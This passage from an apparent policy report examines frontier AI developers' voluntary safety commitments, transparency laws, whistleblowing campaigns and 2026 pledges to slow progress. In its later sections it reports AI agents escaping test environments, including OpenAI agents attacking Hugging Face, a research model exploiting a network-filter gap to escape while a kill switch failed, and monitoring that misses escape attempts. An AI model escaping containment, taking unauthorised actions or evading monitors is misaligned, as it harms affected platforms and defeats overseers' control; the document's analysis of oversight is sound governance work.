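The Future of Life Institute instead gave seven outside experts evidence on each of nine companies and asked them to grade the companies in several areas, including safety frameworks. The two studies produced similar rankings of the five frontier developers that had frameworks.

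| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios noted that several of the experts who graded the companies share that concern, which may have made them harsh. But they were generous to Zhipu, which received a D- for its framework without having one, because they gave it some credit for its safety team and for signing commitments.

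### Who has weakened a framework?

The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks line by line. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also weakened its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, saying instead that it "may" do so.

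Google DeepMind made similar changes later in 2025. One of its thresholds had covered AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils that had a role in safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models.

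Some of these changes may be harmless. A company can simplify a public document while keeping stricter rules internally, and it may learn that an early threshold was badly chosen. This is why the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons when they make such changes. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable explanation for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so both companies seem to have broken their Seoul promise to explain changes, even if the changes themselves were justified.

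### The White House promises of 2023

Nine of the original Seoul signatories had already made voluntary promises to the White House. Seven companies signed these in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises covered eight subjects, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and reporting what models can do. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight in the opening paragraphs of their commitments.

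Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

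The average score was 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored highest: OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six also published a Seoul framework. Companies that keep one voluntary promise therefore tend to keep others, which suggests that their size and existing interest in safety matter at least as much as the wording of a pledge.

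The scores also varied greatly between promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which is a safety measure but also useful advertising. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could count only what was public, so some of these companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But companies might also be expected to neglect this promise, because protection from theft is expensive and customers can't see it.

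The Seoul governments repeated the White House's mistake of creating no way to monitor the promises, but they improved on its design by asking for a specific document by a specific date. This makes compliance easier to check. A journalist can confirm that Mistral has not published a framework just by looking for one, while Wang and colleagues needed 480 judgements to determine whether 16 companies had kept their White House commitments.

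### What happened at later summits?

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If governments had settled on shared thresholds, companies would have lost much of their freedom to choose their own.

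The Paris summit of February 2025 was the natural occasion to ask the companies what they had done. OpenAI prepared for that question with *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which opens its account of managing frontier risks with the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it signed in Seoul. But the hosts had shifted the focus away from safety, calling Paris an "Action Summit" where Bletchley had been a "Safety Summit". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the meeting turned to promoting AI and exposed deep divisions between governments. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul declaration, signed the one in Paris. The summit that was supposed to enforce the deadline thus put little pressure on the companies that had missed it.

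At India's "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman predicted that more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute, he added that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms". This reverses the order set in Seoul, where companies agreed to decide which risks were intolerable before building the systems that posed them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, focused on unequal access to AI and changes to work, and called on governments to set "rules of the road".

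### What did the pledge add?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that the three developers with the longest record on safety frameworks had them before the Seoul summit, so they provide little evidence of what the summit added. At most, the pledge prompted the nine frameworks that other signatories published afterwards.

Meta is probably the best evidence that the Seoul commitments had some effect. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, were the most prominent sceptics of extreme AI risk at any major developer. Without the pledge, Meta would have had little reason to publish a document in February 2025 describing catastrophes that its own models might cause. The evidence from xAI is weaker because its founder has warned about AI since at least 2014.

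Some of the nine would soon have had to write a framework anyway. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI must give one to EU regulators. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law has become a stronger influence than the Seoul commitments. A reasonable guess is that Seoul led several companies to write their frameworks six months to a year earlier, and led a few smaller companies to write one when they might never have done so.

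The pledge may also have helped make those laws possible, since legislators could more easily require safety frameworks once a dozen companies had shown they could write them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, whereas the Seoul text set no penalty. But the fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the law may encourage developers to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

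At least one model has crossed a threshold that its developer wrote to meet the Seoul commitments. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI specified levels of dangerous ability that would require action. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's level for cyberattacks. xAI released the model without the usual report on its safety tests, although it had promised to share such results. Its final framework, published in August, dropped those ability thresholds but kept limits on how often a model may answer dangerous requests. xAI could argue that the draft did not bind it, though the draft was the only framework it had when the Seoul deadline arrived.

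Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is more encouraging. Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product, but the Seoul commitments had little to do with the decision. Anthropic had its own safety policy eight months before the summit, and any company would see the danger in such a model without having signed a pledge.

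Anthropic released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The department used its powers over exports, so it did not need Anthropic to agree that the model had crossed a threshold.

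## Do low-cost transparency demands change what developers do?

Campaigners cannot suspend a model, so many ask developers for information, which developers will give up more easily.

A developer has usually run its safety tests by the time it releases a model. Writing up the results might take a few days or weeks of staff time, and a model's score on a test of biological knowledge does little to help a competitor build a better model. This is why the developer in the earlier example was better off publishing than refusing, whatever its rival did.

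Two Californian bills provide some evidence that developers object less to transparency demands than to legal liability. SB 1047 contained many more measures than SB 53 that would have made AI companies legally liable. The companies mostly opposed it, although xAI and Anthropic eventually came round, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 focused on transparency and whistleblower protection, and Newsom signed it the following year. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, industry associations still objected to SB 53, but no individual AI company openly did, and Anthropic supported it.

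Some disclosures help competitors more than others. Training data affects how good a model is, so developers have a commercial reason to keep that data secret. xAI has gone to court against a California law on disclosing training data, and the Open Markets Institute is helping to defend the law. Disclosure can also delay a launch, because a developer that has promised to publish its test results on launch day may have to wait until the report is ready.

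### How publication could change conduct

A developer that expects to publish a bad result may fix the problem first, or hold the model back, to avoid embarrassment. This works only if somebody reads the report and cares about it. A demand to publish test results also gives developers a reason to skip tests that might reveal problems, so campaigners need to specify which tests they want.

Publication also lets outsiders compare developers. If two developers describe their tests in detail and a third doesn't, journalists can ask the third why. But comparison can also lower standards, because a developer that publishes ten pages looks open when its competitors publish six.

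Published rules help people who have more power over a developer than protesters do. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe can report a breach of the company's own rule to the board or a regulator. Published statements can also create legal liability, because a company that describes safeguards it doesn't have may have deceived its customers. It would be harder to sue a company for deception if it had said nothing.

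### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report |
| April 9 | Journalists report that the model card is missing |
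| Mid-April | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| May | Google says a fuller technical report will come with the final version |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| August 29 | PauseAI UK publishes an open letter from parliamentarians |

PauseAI organised protests as well as the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now carries 63 names, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked Google DeepMind to:

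- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, and give the dates of their tests

The first request was a response to Google's excuse that the early version was "experimental". The signatories argued that this label made no difference when anyone on the internet could use the model.

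Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks during development, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The Seoul text partly supports the company, because it sets no deadline for reporting on each model. But it does require companies to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in testing, and Google had earlier refused to tell journalists whether the institute had taken part.

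Google published the longer report two months before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the gap about a week before the six-page card appeared. Press criticism could have hastened the card, but Google may equally have planned to publish it then.

The campaign did obtain one new fact. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the public release. The institute's testers therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it, and few people would have guessed this from the company's statement about checks during development.

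Google documented its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, sooner. It published a model card on launch day in November 2025 and named the institute among the bodies given early access. The campaign may deserve some credit. However, Newsom had signed SB 53 seven weeks earlier, and from January the law would require developers to publish a report no later than the day they deployed a new frontier model. Publishing one model card promptly also falls short of the standing timetable that the parliamentarians wanted.

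### The model that OpenAI said needed no report

In April 2025, while Google faced criticism over Gemini, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it did not intend to write one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 scored below OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on many benchmarks, but it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly programming tests.

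OpenAI's defence is more awkward for campaigners than Google's delay. A timetable for safety reports would have shown that Google was late, but it doesn't help when a company decides which of its own models need a report. The Seoul text defines frontier AI narrowly and doesn't settle which models need one either. According to Nolan, Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's first one, so comparing the three companies that spring would not have embarrassed any of them very much.

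OpenAI responded to the criticism. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it opened an online Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety tests more often, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports. In November it published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for an update whose safeguards were largely the same as its predecessor's, which was more than GPT-4.1 had received. But GPT-5.1 belonged to OpenAI's main line of models, so the company would have struggled to argue that it was not a frontier model. A report on a model that OpenAI considers minor would be better evidence of a change in practice.

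### Publishing the rules for whistleblowers

A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report wrongdoing, who will investigate and how the company will protect them. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, began a campaign asking AI companies to publish theirs. AIWI argues in *AI Companies*, an open call with more than 35 signatories, that these policies contain no trade secrets. By then, only OpenAI had published its policy. It did so in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising the company.

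| Company | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three-page policy | 13-page policy |
| Anthropic | Fragments | Policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral | No full policy | No full policy |

The text of OpenAI's new policy is a substantial improvement. It makes AI safety concerns a separate category and promises to acknowledge reports within two business days. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new text at least partly met eight. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. SB 53's whistleblower protections had also taken effect on January 1, less than two weeks before OpenAI announced the new policy, which refers to the law.

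Rivalry is another possible cause. The Information presented OpenAI's revision as one-upping Anthropic, which had published its own policy a month earlier. But OpenAI was already working on the 13-page document, so Anthropic's policy probably didn't prompt it to start.

Anthropic's case is better evidence that the campaign worked, because the company published its whistleblowing policy within five months and had no scandal of its own to respond to. The policy is narrower than OpenAI's. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee who thinks the company has misread its own rules would therefore usually have to complain to the person who interprets them. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

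One company, which AIWI has not named, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. The belief that developers are locked in a race cannot explain that reaction, because a rival gains nothing from reading a complaints procedure. Developers' worry about whistleblower protection laws is more plausible. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against such laws, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, and an employee who goes to a regulator or a newspaper might indeed disclose some.

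Publishing a whistleblowing policy can also do harm if the system behind it is weak, because the policy could lead employees to trust a channel that doesn't protect them. AIWI cites research finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. AIWI therefore wants companies to also publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many people leave after making one.

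### Do bad grades embarrass anyone?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines many separate disclosures into a single grade for each company that journalists can quote. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic ranked first of six companies with a C, and the rest received a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Anthropic ranked first again in the 2026 edition, with a C+.

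If embarrassment worked well, grades should rise from one edition to the next. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta improved. OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because the Future of Life Institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks without behaving any worse. Meta's improvement is also hard to credit to the index, because the company published a more detailed safety framework as legal deadlines approached.

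The index has been more successful at getting information from companies. The institute surveys them about things they rarely discuss in public, such as how they test models before using them internally, and five of the nine companies replied in 2026. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and all three received an F. Not replying may have lowered their grades, but it also suggests that a scorecard has the most influence over companies that want a reputation for safety, even though they need that influence least.

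### How publication became compulsory

SB 53 legally requires much of what campaigners were asking for. Since January 1, 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, they must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems.

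Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published on Public.Law, sets the same maximum fine of $1 million per violation for prohibited false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish their safety rules. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

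Illinois went further by requiring an independent third party to audit each developer's safety practices every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the Californian and New York legislation. Without audits, a developer can publish an excellent framework and ignore it until an employee or an accident reveals the breach. An auditor may find the breach earlier, but only if the developer hands over enough information.

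The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for developers to show that they are obeying the AI Act. Signatories give regulators a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, though the public may see only summaries. Fines for breaking the Act are much larger than the American ones. They can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

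One document can satisfy several of these laws. METR (2025) published a template framework that draws on the EU code and SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework based on the same two sets of rules. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separating the documents makes each one clearer but may limit what a state can enforce. If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break a stricter promise in the older one without risking a fine.

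### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with its assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied in a statement, quoted in Barmann's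 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company added that it takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general.

The case shows how published statements can create liability. Because OpenAI had described its safeguards, Bonta could compare the description with what happened. But the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state did not need SB 53 to bring such a case. Those laws also let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous testing, and such an order could affect the company far more than a $1 million fine.

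The case also shows how much a developer can leave out of what it publishes. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it still lacks details of all the incidents, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If these claims are right, neither voluntary reports nor the first year of SB 53 gave the public an accurate picture of what was happening inside the company.

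### Does disclosure take the place of restraint?

In the first half of 2026, the leading developers published more about safety while backing away from their promises to pause. Critics can reasonably suspect that disclosure has become a substitute for restraint. A legislator who passes a transparency law can claim to have dealt with the danger, and a company can respond to a demand to slow down by pointing to a long report. Under SB 53, a developer with a permissive enough framework could honestly describe a serious risk and still release the model. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, praised the law for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", but critics dislike it for the same reason.

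The timing doesn't prove that transparency replaced tougher measures. Anthropic said it gave up its promise because of the race, which would have existed without any transparency law. SB 53 also didn't displace the tougher SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. It would be evidence of substitution if, for example, a developer offered to publish more in exchange for a legislature dropping a limit on training.

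Supporters of transparency reply that nobody can enforce restraint without it. A developer that has promised to pause if its rivals pause needs to know what they are doing, and a regulator can't punish a breach it never hears about. This argument is good for some disclosures but weak for others. A model card published on launch day comes too late to help enforce a halt to training, because the model has already been trained. A whistleblowing policy could help much earlier, if employees trust it enough to use it.

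SB 53 does require something closer to the reporting that a pause would need. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. But these summaries are confidential, so a rival cannot read them when deciding whether to keep its own promise to pause.

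## What did developers bind themselves to when they backed slower progress in 2026?

Between June and November 2026, the heads of the leading American developers came to believe that AI was advancing too fast, and said so publicly. A company that backs slower progress may mean that it will slow down, that it will slow down if its rivals do, or that it wants a government to slow everyone down. The table shows which of these meanings apply to each of the main statements.

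| Statement | Promised outright | Depended on rivals | Asked of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Help with building systems to check that everyone has stopped | A slowdown or temporary pause, which Anthropic "expects" it would join | Stronger policy than transparency laws |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nothing | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
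| Amodei's essay, September 12 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Evaluators at every frontier developer, help with coordination, talks with authoritarian states |
| White House accord, September 29 | Four layers of controls and audits | Nothing | Nothing, though laws may follow |
| Amodei's essay, November 30 | A 14-day wait, a training delay and a pause in new releases | Nothing | A law with five elements |
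| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | A decision by society on where the limits should be |

### From June to the September essay

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That month, Amodei (2026) conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for mild measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

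OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's central idea as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Neither company committed to slowing down on its own.

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Even if the government had granted the request in full, no developer would have had to slow down, because the tools would only have made slowing down possible. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed and added that he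 would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in an essay on September 12. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, he had thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. He believed that even an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

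The essay's only unconditional promise was to admit embedded evaluators, which would not by itself slow development. Amodei also defined pacing loosely, as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming it. A rival could agree to all of this without changing its plans for the following month.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three rivals agreed within nine hours of the essay's publication at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

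None of the three named a rate of progress or a date. Altman's reply was the most substantial because he soon added a promise. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

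The day before Amodei's essay came out, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The agreement of September 12 was therefore less sudden than it looked, and Amodei's essay may have made it safe for the others to say what they already thought.

### Four layers of control

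The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. But just over two weeks later, on September 29, he brought the companies to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use it in place of the term "artificial intelligence".

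Six people signed for the industry: Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
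- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The reference to hacking came from cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

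The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to the measures either way. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

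### Is the accord stronger than the Seoul commitments?

All six companies in the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments, five of them in 2024 and Nvidia by February 2025. The accord did not include the Chinese, European and Middle Eastern companies that had signed at Seoul.

| | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company defines the level of risk it would find intolerable | The four layers include none |
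| Halting development | A company must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold | A company must fix the problems that its staff and auditors identify |
| Verification | A company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | An independent outsider assesses the company's controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially secret information | A committee of the board |
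| Penalties | None | None |

The accord's verification terms are stronger than those agreed at Seoul, which a company could satisfy by explaining that no outsider had examined its models. The accord requires an outside assessment and makes named people inside the company responsible for acting on the results. A board committee that has received a written warning will also find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

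The accord is much weaker than the Seoul text on stopping. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to escape. The Seoul text requires the company to ask whether the remaining risk is above its threshold and, if so, to stop. Under the accord, the company has to repair the monitoring but may keep training in the meantime. The accord's four layers also contain no limit on the pace of progress, although four of the six companies had endorsed slower progress, through their own leaders or Hassabis, less than three weeks earlier.

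Basu describes the accord as deliberately light. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership.

### What have the signatories done since?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on the part about outside assessment, with arrangements that go beyond an ordinary audit. In October Anthropic admitted six METR staff as embedded evaluators. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

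The accord probably did little to bring about embedded evaluators, since Anthropic had promised them 17 days before the signing and Altman had said that OpenAI would follow by September 16. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had made no such promise, so they are a better test of what the accord added. None of the four appears to have announced anything comparable, though they may have hired auditors without publicising it, which the accord allows. The companies also do not appear to have published any standards from their regular meetings.

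OpenAI has also tightened the internal controls that make up the accord's first layer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes training its frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to test the barriers around them continually. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But OpenAI had a more pressing reason than the accord for these measures, because one of its models had escaped nine days before the signing.

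### Two proposals on one day

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published plans for slower progress.

Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the details, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
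- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- A developer could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

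This is far more than Amodei had asked of government in September. A power to block training would apply to the models that developers use only internally, which transparency laws barely cover.

Anthropic's own steps were smaller. The company delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that detect misuse. It also committed to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, though the wait still allows safety and security work. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if the law also bound its rivals. Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end any of them without breaking its word.

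Even a short delay may matter when the leading developers are close together. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a typical lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it.

Critics doubt that good examples of this kind make up for how fast Anthropic works the rest of the time. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others up to its safety standards, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and so thinks that pulling others up to them doesn't justify the acceleration. He still supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress.

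Altman and Brockman made a more sweeping promise with less substance. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to this. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI would decide for itself what counts as surrendering control. A company that believed it could keep control would feel free to go ahead.

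Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but they suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

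OpenAI had by then given up some secrecy to prepare for such an agreement. A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal scores on a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped developers would use the measure to compare their progress, and he acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Publishing them did not slow development, but a developer that believes it is in a race would normally keep such scores private.

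### OpenAI stops without its rivals

Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the employees who signed in July, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI stopped part of its training three weeks later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change of pace it announced on August 18 to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, its upcoming model, might reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause was to last two weeks and covered some of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, so OpenAI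 did not stop releasing models for long.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. An internal research model had found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used it to escape a restricted training environment. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

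On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had not yet balanced this against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions.

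OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Unlike the marchers' pledge, this condition does not depend on rivals. It resembles the unilateral promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the product delay, goes a little further by arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, though it considers the standard of aviation or nuclear power a distant goal.

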